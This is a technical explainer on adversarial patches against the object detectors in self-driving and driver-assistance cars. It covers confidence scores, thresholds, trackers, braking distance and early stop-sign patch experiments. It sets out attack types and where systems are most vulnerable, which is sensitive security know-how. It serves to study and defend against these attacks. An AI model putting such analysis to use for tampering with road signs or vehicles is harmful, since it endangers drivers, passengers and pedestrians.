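# Adversarial patches on stop signs and parked cars: when a drop in detection confidence becomes a safety problem

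## How a driving system detects stop signs and parked cars

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, confined to one area, optimised to make a computer-vision model err. A patch on a stop sign or a parked car usually targets an object detector, the neural network that finds and labels things in the images from a vehicle's camera. The detector gives each thing it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1, which a patch can lower. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) traces the first attacks on sign recognition to 2017.

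A confidence drop is the fall in the detector's score when someone adds a patch and changes nothing else. Whether the vehicle then runs the stop sign or hits the parked car depends on the software that uses the detector's output, the vehicle's other sensors, and how much distance is left to stop.

### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

A modular driving system runs a detector, a tracker, a planner and a controller as separate programs, each working on the output of the one before. They repeat this cycle many times a second. In *AdROD* (2026), a paper on defending detectors, a simulated vehicle approaching a stop sign runs the cycle 20 times a second. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 mph moves about 0.67 metres between frames. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres,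 the distance at which they assume the stop line leaves the camera's view. With those settings, a car at a constant 30 mph has about three seconds, or some 60 frames, to detect the sign.

The detector takes in a whole frame and predicts boxes, each with a position, a size, a class such as "stop sign" or "car", and a confidence score. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, do this in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose candidate regions and then classify and refine them, which is slower but has usually been more accurate.

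The paper that introduced YOLO, *You Only Look Once* (2015), gives the score a formal definition. For a given class it is

$$\Pr(\text{class} \mid \text{object}) \times \Pr(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU}$$

where IoU, intersection over union, is the area that the predicted box shares with the true box, divided by the area that the two cover together. The network outputs the last two factors as one number. To take invented figures: if the network gives a 0.9 chance that the box holds an object, a 0.95 chance that the object is a stop sign, and an expected overlap of 0.8, the score is 0.68. A patch could lower the product through any of the factors, by making the region look less like an object, by making the object look less like a stop sign, or by spoiling the fit of the box. Later detectors vary the recipe, but they still use the score to rank and filter boxes.

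*ByteTraX* (O'Shea-Wheller, 2026) notes that the scores of true and false detections often overlap substantially, and that both distributions depend on the training data and on where the model is used. A score of 0.68 therefore can't safely be read as a 68% chance that the object is a stop sign. Low scores correlate with error, but many real objects also get low scores without any attack.

A detector's raw output contains several overlapping boxes around the same sign. The clean-up procedure in *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) first discards every box whose score is below a chosen detection threshold. Non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the next highest remaining box until all have been checked. Ultralytics,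 the company behind the current YOLO software, sets the default threshold at 0.25 and the default overlap limit at 0.5. These are starting values for general-purpose software, and carmakers can change them.

Some newer detectors can skip non-maximum suppression. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an output stage that gives one box per object. They also note that most detectors built on convolutional networks still need suppression, and Ultralytics' documentation has it switched on by default for YOLO26.

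An object passes this filter if at least one of its boxes scores above the threshold, so a patch can hide a sign only by pushing every box on it below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, a box whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.60 still passes. When no box on a real object passes, the frame counts as a missed detection. Missed detections also happen without patches. Wang and colleagues found that YOLOv3, now an old model, detected a stop sign with no patch in every frame within 20 metres but in only 80.1% of frames between 20 and 25 metres.

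The remaining boxes go to the tracker, which links them across frames so that the planner receives one stop sign instead of a separate detection from each frame. In the usual method, as O'Shea-Wheller describes it, a motion model predicts where each known object should appear next. This model is often a Kalman filter, which corrects a running prediction with each new measurement. The tracker measures how much each new box overlaps the predicted one, sometimes compares their appearance too, and uses a matching algorithm to pair boxes with objects. The record of one object across frames is called its track.

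Two settings decide when a track begins and ends. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) repeats a recommendation from earlier work to open a track only after 0.2 seconds of steady detections and delete it only after 2 seconds without a match, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. The opening rule screens out stray false detections, and the deletion rule keeps a track through occasional missed detections. To stop a track from opening, a patch only has to break up every run of six good frames, but to get an existing track deleted, it has to prevent the sign from being detected for 60 frames in a row, during which a car at 30 mph covers about 27 metres.

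Other designs make an established track even harder to lose. Many trackers receive only the boxes that score above the threshold, so correct boxes with low scores are discarded before tracking. *ByteTrack* (2021) introduced a tracker that matches high-scoring boxes to tracks first, then tries to match low-scoring boxes to the remaining tracks. A patch that lowers an already tracked sign's score from 0.8 to 0.2 may therefore fail to break the track, provided the detector passes on the low-scoring box. Because low-scoring boxes only extend existing tracks, this method doesn't help with a sign that never had a high-scoring box. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a component with a similar purpose, which uses the track to fill in when the detector's output suddenly stops.

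Carmakers appear to keep detected signs in memory for longer than an ordinary track, which typically lasts less than three seconds without fresh detections. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested commercial vehicles and inferred that spatial memorisation is common in them. A system with spatial memorisation stores a detected sign and its location until the vehicle has passed that location. One good detection at any point on the approach can therefore be enough, even if the system does not detect the sign again.

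The planner turns tracked objects and map data into a path with a speed at each point. According to Autoware's *Stop Line* documentation, the planner handles a stop line by inserting a stop point on the path, setting the speed beyond that point to zero, and lifting the restriction once the vehicle has stood still for the required time. The controller operates the throttle and brakes to follow the plan. Wang and colleagues took the speed controller for their simulated car from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. It is a PID controller, which sets the braking from the current gap between planned and actual speed, the sum of that gap over time, and how fast the gap is changing.

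A detection, however high its confidence score, cannot help the car stop in time if it arrives after the last point where braking would be enough. The critical range is the stretch of road where a detection can still change whether the vehicle stops in time. Its length depends on speed and braking. Researchers therefore distinguish the component level, meaning the detector's output on its own, from the vehicle level, meaning what the whole vehicle does, because a patch can be effective at one level and ineffective at the other.

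Some newer systems, including the planners attacked in *Off the Rails* (2026), produce a driving path from camera images without a separate detector. Researchers can't measure the confidence score of a stop-sign box in these systems, so they have to examine the path itself.

### What an attacker wants and what an attacker knows

*Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) gives a general definition of an adversarial perturbation as one that changes a model's decision while leaving the input signal close to the original. A patch can be plainly visible but must stay within a set area. Because it is a physical object in the street, it has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light.

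A hiding attack aims to make the system miss a real object, while an appearing attack aims to make it detect an object that is not there. Modas and colleagues list misclassification as a separate aim, for example making the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. In that case too, the planner receives no stop sign, even though the detector has drawn an accurate box around it.

Sign recognition often uses a detector to find the sign and a separate classifier to name it. This distinction matters when reading older studies, because Pavlitska and colleagues observed in 2023 that attacks on classifiers were still the most common. A classifier works on an image of a sign that has already been found, so a patch that makes it misclassify the sign is little evidence that a detector would miss the sign in a full street scene.

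Spatial memorisation makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. In their study of commercial systems, Wang and colleagues explain that a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect and store the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once, because the system then stores the false sign.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, as Modas and colleagues define it, the attacker can observe only the system's output. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

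The commercial software in cars is closed, and Wang and colleagues know of no generally effective way to reverse-engineer it. They therefore treat transfer attacks as the realistic threat. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises a patch on a publicly available model and hopes that it also works on the unknown model in the car, whose output the attacker need not see beforehand. White-box experiments assume full knowledge of the target model, so their success rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for an attacker without that knowledge. Both white-box and transfer success rates are useful to safety engineers, since designs leak and carmakers may build on public models.

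### Why a stop sign is not a parked car

A stop sign is a flat plate identified by its colour, its shape and the word on it. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can help to check a camera's detection of one. Waymo (2021), describing its self-driving system in San Francisco, says lidar can help to settle whether a stop sign detected by the cameras is only a reflection in a shop window. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that sign recognition can use only camera images, so other sensors such as lidar cannot make up for its errors. However, Waymo's example does not show that lidar could recover a real sign that the cameras missed.

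A driving system can also use a stored map to identify stop signs. Waymo maps an area in detail, including its stop signs, before it starts operating there, and matches the map with live sensor data. The maps also include stop signs that apply to other drivers. In an example from Waymo (2020), the map shows a stop sign for a car on the crossing street, and the system can compare that car's speed with what the sign requires.

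Autoware relies more heavily on the map. According to Autoware's *Stop line* mapping guide, its stop-line module uses only stop lines that the map ties to a stop sign. A patch on the physical sign could not change what this module does, because the module does not use the camera to find the sign. However, the guide warns that a mapped stop line does not make the vehicle stop unless a separate rule entry refers to it. A sign that a road crew put up yesterday has no entry, so a vehicle that has to obey new or temporary signs still needs to detect them.

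A parked car is a large solid object, so a driving system can detect it without interpreting its surface markings. Lidar returns points from the car's surface whatever pattern is on the paint. Autoware runs several detectors in parallel, including one that pairs camera bounding boxes with clusters of lidar points, and merges their results. Alongside the list of recognised objects, it also sends the planner raw obstacle points and an occupancy grid, a map of which patches of ground have something on them. If a printed pattern removed the label "car", the planner could still have evidence that something solid was in the way.

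Radar is a less certain backup for detecting parked cars, because the radar detector in the Autoware documentation is for moving objects. Lidar can still be attacked. Modas and colleagues review attacks that use laser devices or specially shaped objects, but these require something other than a printed pattern. The extra sensors protect only vehicles that have them and use their data in braking decisions. On a car with only cameras, a patch on a parked vehicle and a patch on a sign both attack the same source of information, though a map may still include the sign and will not include a particular parked car.

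### What each error costs

If the vehicle misses a stop sign, it may cross a junction without yielding. In their simulator tests, Wang and colleagues count a run as a violation as soon as the vehicle passes the stop line. Whether a violation leads to a crash depends on who else is at the junction. If the vehicle misses a parked car in its path, it will hit the car unless another sensor or a person intervenes.

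False detections are also dangerous, because a vehicle can brake for a sign or car that is not there. Jia and colleagues identify the hazard as an emergency stop and the rear-end crash that may follow. An engineer therefore cannot solve hiding attacks by setting the detection threshold near zero. A lower threshold keeps more low-confidence boxes on real signs, but it also keeps more boxes on things that are not signs, and the vehicle would brake for some of those every day, even without an attacker.

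How much a detection error matters also depends on whether a person is supervising the car. Sign recognition is already common as driver assistance: Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of camera-based systems at 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023. In many of these cars the system mainly shows the sign to the driver, though some, including Teslas, can also react to it automatically. The driver is supposed to supervise in both cases, so a stop sign the system misses causes harm only if the driver misses it too. That is unlikely for someone paying attention, but more likely for someone who has come to rely on the system. In a driverless Waymo car, the passengers sit in the back and need not know how to drive, so the map, the other sensors and the software have to catch the error.

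## From a lower score to a missed object

Suppose a detector keeps every box that scores at least 0.5. One patch lowers a stop sign's score from 0.90 to 0.60, and another lowers a different sign's score from 0.70 to 0.40. Both scores drop by 0.30, but the planner still receives the first sign and loses the second because the first had a larger margin, the gap between the score and the detection threshold. Before the attack, the margins were 0.40 and 0.20.

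The number of objects a system misses depends on the size of the confidence drop, the starting score, the threshold, how much scores vary between frames, the tracker's rules, and the vehicle's stopping distance. The scores in the calculations below are illustrative, while the tracker and braking settings come from published work.

### Scores that vary from frame to frame

A detector gives the same sign a slightly different score in each frame, because the distance, angle and light keep changing. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With a threshold $\tau$, the detector misses the sign in a share of frames equal to

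$$m = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

If $\sigma = 0.10$ and $\tau = 0.5$, an unpatched sign's mean score of 0.85 is 3.5 standard deviations above the threshold, and the detector misses the sign in about 0.02% of frames. A patch that lowers the mean to 0.60 leaves it one standard deviation above the threshold and raises the miss rate to 16%. If the mean falls to 0.45, the miss rate is 69%. The first 0.25 drop in mean score adds 16 percentage points to the miss rate, and the next 0.15 adds 53.

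Moving the threshold has just as large an effect:

| Mean score | Missed at threshold 0.25 | Missed at threshold 0.5 | Missed at threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | under 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 0.60 | 0.02% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 2% | 69% | 93% |

Ultralytics' default threshold is 0.25, and *ByteTrack* uses 0.6 by default to separate high scores from low ones. With a mean score of 0.45, the same patched sign is therefore missed in 2% of frames at a threshold of 0.25 and in 93% at 0.6. The attacker doesn't control the threshold and may not know it.

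The bell curve is only an approximation. Real scores can't exceed 1, for example, but this matters little here because only the lower tail produces misses. The spread of scores matters more. At a mean of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a miss rate of 2%, and one of 0.20 gives 31%. Averages over a whole approach can also mislead. If the mean score is 0.85 for half the frames and 0.35 for the other half, the average is still 0.60, but with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each half, the detector misses 47% of the frames instead of 16%.

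### How engineers choose the threshold

Engineers usually choose the threshold on a set of labelled images. At each candidate value they count the true positives (boxes that match a real object), the false positives (boxes that match nothing) and the false negatives (real objects without a box). A box usually counts as a match if its overlap with the true box, measured by IoU, is at least 0.5. From these counts they calculate

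$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives the precision-recall curve. An engineer who picks a point on this curve is also picking the threshold that produced it.

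*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports results on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a large set of driving videos. YOLO11m found 76% of cars with a precision of 85%, while Faster R-CNN found 81% with a precision of 48%. For every 100 real cars, Faster R-CNN found about five more and produced about 73 more false boxes. Lowering the threshold on a single detector involves the same kind of tradeoff, although these results come from two different detectors.

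Most detection papers report average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. This number can't settle where to put the threshold. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, show that it is highest at a threshold of 0, where the detector keeps every box however doubtful. They prefer a measure that Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, also used, the localisation-recall-precision error:

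$$\text{LRP} = \frac{N_{FP} + N_{FN} + \sum_{i \in TP} E_{loc}(i)}{N_{FP} + N_{FN} + N_{TP}}$$

$E_{loc}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how badly a correct box fits its object. A very low threshold adds false positives and a very high one adds false negatives, so the overall error has a minimum in between. An engineer can set the threshold there. But the formula gives one false box and one missed object equal weight, which is hard to justify for a stop sign.

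Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, make the engineer state the exchange rate. Their setting $\lambda$ is the number of false alarms that the engineer would accept to avoid one miss. Suppose a box has a probability $p$ of being a real object. Keeping it costs $1-p$ false alarms on average, and dropping it costs $\lambda p$. Keeping it is the cheaper choice when

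$$p \geq \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 0.5 with $\lambda = 1$, 0.25 with $\lambda = 3$, and about 0.09 with $\lambda = 10$. Many engineers instead pick the threshold with the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Taylor and colleagues find that on their training data this choice corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 1.8, so an engineer who tunes for F1 implicitly treats a missed object as less than twice as bad as a false alarm.

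### Why a score is not a probability

The cost rule works only if $p$ is a real probability. A detector is calibrated when its scores can be read as probabilities, so about 80% of the boxes that score 0.8 are correct.

The usual test is the detection expected calibration error, or D-ECE, which *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) adapted from an older measure for classifiers. In its simplest form, the tester sorts the boxes into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin, $\bar{p}_j$, with the precision there:

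$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{j} \frac{|D_j|}{|D|} \left| \bar{p}_j - \text{precision}(j) \right|$$

$|D_j|$ is the number of boxes in bin $j$, and $|D|$ is the total number of boxes. Suppose 60 boxes have an average confidence of 0.9 but only 80% of them are right, and 40 boxes have an average confidence of 0.4 but 50% of them are right. Each bin is off by 0.1, so the overall error is also 0.1.

Detectors differ widely on this measure. In clear weather, Mahin and colleagues found errors of about 0.02 for three YOLO models, 0.20 for Faster R-CNN and 0.44 for DETR, a transformer-based detector. In fog, rain, snow and darkness, the YOLO models stayed below 0.02, while Faster R-CNN reached 0.28 and DETR 0.58. Part of the error can come from post-processing, the steps applied to the neural network's output. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that these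 steps in Faster R-CNN turned object scores that were too low into scores that were too high.

A well-calibrated detector can still miss many objects. At night YOLO11m's calibration error fell from 0.021 to 0.014, but its recall for cars also fell, from 76% to 60%. Calibration concerns only the boxes that a detector outputs. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a missed object has no score to check. It also warns that the many boxes with scores near zero distort the measure, so a low error may be a poor guide to the few boxes near the threshold.

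Engineers can easily recalibrate a trained detector. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted an isotonic regression, a curve that maps each raw score to a corrected one without reversing the order of the scores. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, this cut one detector's calibration error from 12.8 to 1.3 percentage points. When they fitted the same kind of curve on images from a different collection, the error was 14.2 points, higher than with no correction. The detector's average precision stayed at 44.1 throughout, as expected, because the correction doesn't change which boxes rank above which. Recalibration can help an engineer choose a sensible threshold, but if a patch has lowered a real sign's score below those of many false boxes, recalibration won't move the sign back above them.

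A patched sign is also unlike anything in the calibration data. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that work on unfamiliar kinds of image, reports that such a mismatch tends to give some correct boxes low scores, so the system discards them. An attacker who optimises a patch is trying to cause this failure.

This also means that score drops on different detectors aren't comparable. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors and found that the one with the highest calibration error at a threshold of 0.3 had the lowest at 0.7. A drop of 0.30 may correspond to a small change in the chance that the box is right for one detector, and a large change for another.

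### From missed frames to a lost track

The planner acts on tracks, so a single missed frame rarely matters. Wang and colleagues describe the tracker's rules with two numbers. The tracker opens a track after $H$ hits in a row and deletes it after $R$ misses in a row. Apollo, Baidu's driving system, uses $H = 4$ and $R = 6$. Autoware.AI, an earlier version of Autoware, uses 3 and 5, and a research tracker the team also tested uses 4 and 40.

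Assume for now that misses are independent across frames. With $R = 6$, the chance that the detector misses a sign in six given frames is $m^6$, which is 0.000017 for a miss rate of 16% and 0.11 for a miss rate of 69%. A roughly fourfold rise in the miss rate therefore makes six straight misses about 6,400 times as likely. This is why a patch can have a substantial reported miss rate and still never break a track.

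A run of six misses can start at any point in the approach. Over 31 frames, the chance of at least one such run is about 0.04% for the first sign and 71% for the second, so the tracker would probably drop the second sign at some point, if it had ever opened a track for it.

A larger $R$ protects tracks well. With $R = 40$, even a detector with a 69% miss rate has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the object in all of 40 given frames. But at 20 frames a second, the tracker would also keep a false object for two seconds, during which a car at 35 mph travels 31 metres.

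A patch is most likely to work while the tracker is trying to open a track. A detector with a miss rate of 16% detects the object in all of four given frames about half the time, but with a miss rate of 69% it does so less than 1% of the time. How much this difference matters depends on how many attempts the tracker gets before the car has to brake.

### Braking distance and the critical range

A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

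$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. Wang and colleagues use 3.4 m/s² as a safe deceleration and 6.0 m/s² as the maximum. At 35 mph, which is 15.6 metres a second, the car needs about 36 metres at the lower value and 20 metres at the higher one.

They place the near end of the critical range at the minimum braking distance. The far end is where the detector first begins to pick up a sign without a patch. For a sign first detectable at distance $D$, a camera running at $f$ frames a second and a delay of $t$ seconds before the brakes act, the number of useful frames is roughly

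$$n = \frac{f}{v}\left(D - vt - \frac{v^2}{2a}\right)$$

rounded down. Take $D$ as 45 metres, $f$ as 20, and no delay. At 35 mph the car covers 0.78 metres between frames, which leaves 11 useful frames with gentle braking and 31 with hard braking.

The chance that a track forms within $n$ frames takes slightly more work, because the run of hits can start anywhere. Let $h = 1 - m$ be the hit rate and $F(n)$ the chance that $n$ frames contain no run of $H$ hits. Then $F(n) = 1$ while $n$ is smaller than $H$, $F(H) = 1 - h^H$, and for larger $n$

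$$F(n) = F(n-1) - m\,h^H\,F(n-H-1)$$

The subtracted term is the chance that the first full run ends at frame $n$, which happens when $H$ hits follow a miss and no earlier run was long enough. The chance of a track is $1 - F(n)$.

With $H = 4$, and with delays of a quarter and half a second added for illustration, the results are:

| Deceleration | Delay | Useful frames | Track forms, 0.02% missed | Track forms, 16% missed | Track forms, 69% missed |
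|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 m/s² | none | 11 | over 99.9% | 92% | 5% |
| 3.4 m/s² | 0.25 s | 6 | over 99.9% | 66% | 2% |
| 3.4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6.0 m/s² | none | 31 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 17% |
| 6.0 m/s² | 0.25 s | 26 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 14% |
| 6.0 m/s² | 0.5 s | 21 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 11% |

The patch that makes the detector miss 16% of frames is nearly harmless if the car can brake hard, but a real problem if it brakes gently and reacts slowly. The row of zeros appears because, with half a second of delay and gentle braking, the car has time for only one frame and could not confirm even a clean sign. Setting $H = 3$, as in Autoware.AI, raises the chance of a track within 11 frames from 5% to 18% at the 69% miss rate.

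A car that passes the 36-metre point without a track can still stop if it brakes harder. If the track forms at 30 metres, the car has to brake at about 4.1 m/s², which is less comfortable but within its limits. If the track forms only at 15 metres, the car crosses the stop line at about 18 mph even with full braking from that moment. If a parked car were there instead of the stop line, the vehicle would hit it at about 18 mph unless it steered around it.

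Speed has a large effect because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 25 mph, gentle braking takes 18 metres, half of what it takes at 35 mph, and the car also covers less road between frames. It gets 47 useful frames, compared with 11 at 35 mph.

The assumed 45 metres is generous for some detectors. In Wang and colleagues' footage of unpatched signs, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in every frame from 45 metres inward. YOLOv5 detected nothing beyond 40 metres, and YOLOv3 detected the sign in only 12% of frames between 25 and 30 metres. If useful detection starts at 25 metres, a car at 35 mph can't stop gently in time, and hard braking leaves five frames to detect the sign. Wang and colleagues report only settings in which the car never ran the unpatched sign, and their 35 mph results leave out YOLOv3.

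A patch on a parked car has to suppress detection for longer than one on a sign, because a car is bigger and a detector can usually find it from further away. If the car first becomes detectable at 80 metres, hard braking from 35 mph leaves 76 useful frames. At a miss rate of 69%, the extra frames raise the chance of a track from 17% to 38%.

The track also has to last after it forms. If the tracker deletes a sign's track while the car is braking, the planner may release the brakes, although a system with spatial memorisation would keep the stop point.

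### Misses that come in runs

All these figures rest on the assumption that frames are independent, which is almost certainly wrong. Two consecutive frames show the same patch, in the same light, from positions less than a metre apart. If the detector misses the sign in the first, it will probably miss it in the second.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between one frame and the next. After a miss, the chance of another miss is

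$$m + \rho(1 - m)$$

With $\rho = 0$, the chance of another miss straight after a miss is the ordinary miss rate. With $\rho = 0.8$, a value chosen only for illustration, that chance is 83% for a sign with an overall miss rate of 16%. Hits cluster in the same way.

| | 16% missed, independent | 16% missed, correlated | 69% missed, independent | 69% missed, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six given frames all missed | 0.0016% | 6% | 11% | 50% |
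| Track forms within 11 frames | 92% | 91% | 5% | 38% |
| Track forms within 31 frames | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 17% | 71% |

Correlation makes established tracks much easier to break. For the sign with a 16% miss rate, the chance of six straight misses rises about 4,000-fold. But correlation also helps the vehicle find a sign that the patch mostly hides, because the remaining hits arrive in clusters and a cluster of four is enough to open a track. With perfect correlation, the detector detects the sign either in every frame of the approach or in none, so extra frames make no difference.

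The same frame-level miss rate, 69%, can produce a track on 17% of approaches or on 71%. Converting a frame-level attack success rate into a vehicle-level one therefore requires knowing how the misses are spread over time. Wang and colleagues' simulations drop detections at random, with a fixed probability for each five-metre stretch of road. They capture how the miss rate changes with distance, but not how misses cluster within a stretch. Capturing that clustering would require replaying the actual sequence of hits and misses from a video.

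### Trackers that keep low-score boxes

The calculations so far also assume that the system discards every box below the threshold, but *ByteTrack* uses low-scoring boxes to extend existing tracks.

If the tracker accepts boxes with scores down to 0.1 for existing tracks, the patched sign with a mean score of 0.45 falls below that threshold in only 0.02% of frames. This makes it as easy to follow as a clean sign was at the ordinary threshold of 0.5. A tracker that also keeps a lost track for 30 frames, as ByteTrack does by default, would be very unlikely to delete the sign's track.

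Starting a track is harder. A new track needs a box scoring above 0.6, which the patched sign reaches in about 7% of frames. The published algorithm requires only one such box, so if frames are independent, a track has a 53% chance of starting within 11 frames and an 88% chance within 31. If a carmaker required four such boxes in a row, a track would almost never start. An attacker would therefore have to keep the score down from the moment the sign comes into view.

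On MOT17, a benchmark of pedestrian videos, ByteTrack's method confused one person with another 159 times, compared with 291 times for SORT, a simpler tracker that discards low-scoring boxes. The low-scoring boxes that ByteTrack's method kept were mostly real people, even in videos where most low-scoring boxes were false. *ByteTrackV2* (2023) still describes the score threshold as a sensitive setting, but one that mattered less for this method than for SORT.

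The evidence from driving video is more mixed. On BDD100K the method raised a combined accuracy score from 30.9 to 39.4 but also raised identity switches from about 10,000 to 28,000. Low-score matching depends on predicting where an object will appear, and the Kalman filter's predictions failed on these videos because the camera moves so much and the labelled frames are far apart. ByteTrack therefore stopped using the filter there. A production vehicle can correct for its own motion and runs at a higher frame rate, so it should do better, but the pedestrian results shouldn't be applied directly to stop signs.

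### The price of a lower threshold

Lowering the threshold is the more direct remedy, since at 0.25 the detector misses the patched sign in 2% of frames instead of 69%. But *A Hybrid Approach To Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking* (2023) notes that accepting low-scoring boxes adds false positives as well as true ones.

Taylor and colleagues measured how many false boxes a lower threshold produces without any attack. They set the threshold of a YOLOv8x detector so that it would miss no more than 20% of road users on average, using a statistical method that guarantees the rate under certain assumptions. The detector then produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false boxes per image in fog, rain, snow and sand, and between 43 and 117 on night-time images from BDD100K. Between 11% and 18% of objects never had a matching box, even at a threshold of 0.001. Lowering the threshold also can't recover a sign if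 a patch suppresses its box altogether.

Most false boxes never cause braking, because the tracker filters them out first. Suppose there is a 1% chance per frame of a false stop-sign box in some spot where a second one could match it, and frames are independent. At 20 frames a second and $H = 4$, a false track would open about once in 1,400 hours of driving. If a lower threshold raised that chance to 10%, a false track would open more than six times an hour. The tenfold rise in false boxes would produce about a nine-thousandfold rise in false tracks, each of which could make the car brake unnecessarily.

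An engineer could compensate by requiring more hits to open a track. With a threshold of 0.25 and $H = 8$, false tracks would be as rare as before, and the patched sign would get a track within 11 frames 89% of the time instead of 5%. However, any track would take at least 0.4 seconds to open, during which a car at 35 mph travels about six metres.

That trade is less favorable than it looks because it works only against false boxes that flicker. A picture of a stop sign on a billboard, or a reflection of a real one in a shop window, can produce a box in frame after frame. Requiring eight hits in a row screens out few more of these boxes than requiring four, and the lower threshold lets more of them through.

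## Patch experiments on stop-sign detectors

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers disagreed about whether a printed pattern could hide a stop sign from a detector. Much of the argument was about distance. When someone optimises a pattern on a single photograph, the sign's size in the image is known, but a real sign grows and shifts from frame to frame as a car approaches it.

### The dispute of 2017

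Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that the patterns of the time would stop working under these changes. They took 180 photographs of stop signs, altered the first 100 with three standard methods so that an early version of YOLO would miss the signs, and printed the results on A4 paper. They then photographed the prints from two distances. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of the altered ones. The patterns had almost no effect at the longer distance, but YOLO was also missing most of the unaltered prints there, so a pattern had few detections to suppress.

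Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one drive, YOLO labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They concluded that a car could cope by taking a majority vote over recent frames. They acknowledged that their attack may have been weak because it tried to disturb every number the detector produced instead of only the stop-sign score. The attack also optimised each pattern for a single view.

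In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and their colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign using RP2, an algorithm meant to produce attacks that work from many views. A neural network then classified the sign as a different one, which the team had chosen in advance, in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving vehicle. But the network was only a classifier, and the team first cropped each frame to the sign.

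Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the other team's photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and found those in the videos about as well as real signs. Lu and colleagues gave no frame counts because they thought the result too obvious to need a significance test.

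Lu and colleagues suggested that cropping had made the attack look stronger than it was. A tight crop, resized to a standard 32 by 32 pixels, removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to place its own box and rarely does so exactly, so a pattern has to work at many positions within the box. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) repeated this criticism in December. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a printed pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

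### Attacks built for many views

Within months, two teams had produced such patterns. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, extended RP2 so that it lowered the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the image, with the sign at many positions and rotations. They tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of stickers that covered part of it. Their attack success rate was the share of video frames with no stop-sign box:

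| Detector and threshold | Poster indoors | Poster outdoors | Stickers indoors | Stickers outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 0.1 | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, 0.8 | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The team optimised the patterns on YOLOv2, so the second row measures how well they transfer to Faster R-CNN. For YOLOv2 they set the threshold at 0.1 instead of the default 0.25, which made the attack harder. For Faster R-CNN they kept their software's default of 0.8, so a stop-sign box scoring 0.79 counted as a successful attack. The almost equal indoor results for the poster therefore don't show that it worked as well on Faster R-CNN as on YOLOv2. Eykholt and colleagues also don't report how often the detectors missed an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so some of the misses may have had other causes.

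All the filming took place within 30 feet (about 9 metres) of the sign. Even with the hardest braking considered earlier, 6 m/s², a car can stop in 9 metres only from about 23 mph or less. At higher speeds, every frame in these videos was filmed too close to the sign for a detection to help the car stop in time. The stickers worked especially badly when the sign was partly out of view, which happens at the very end of an approach.

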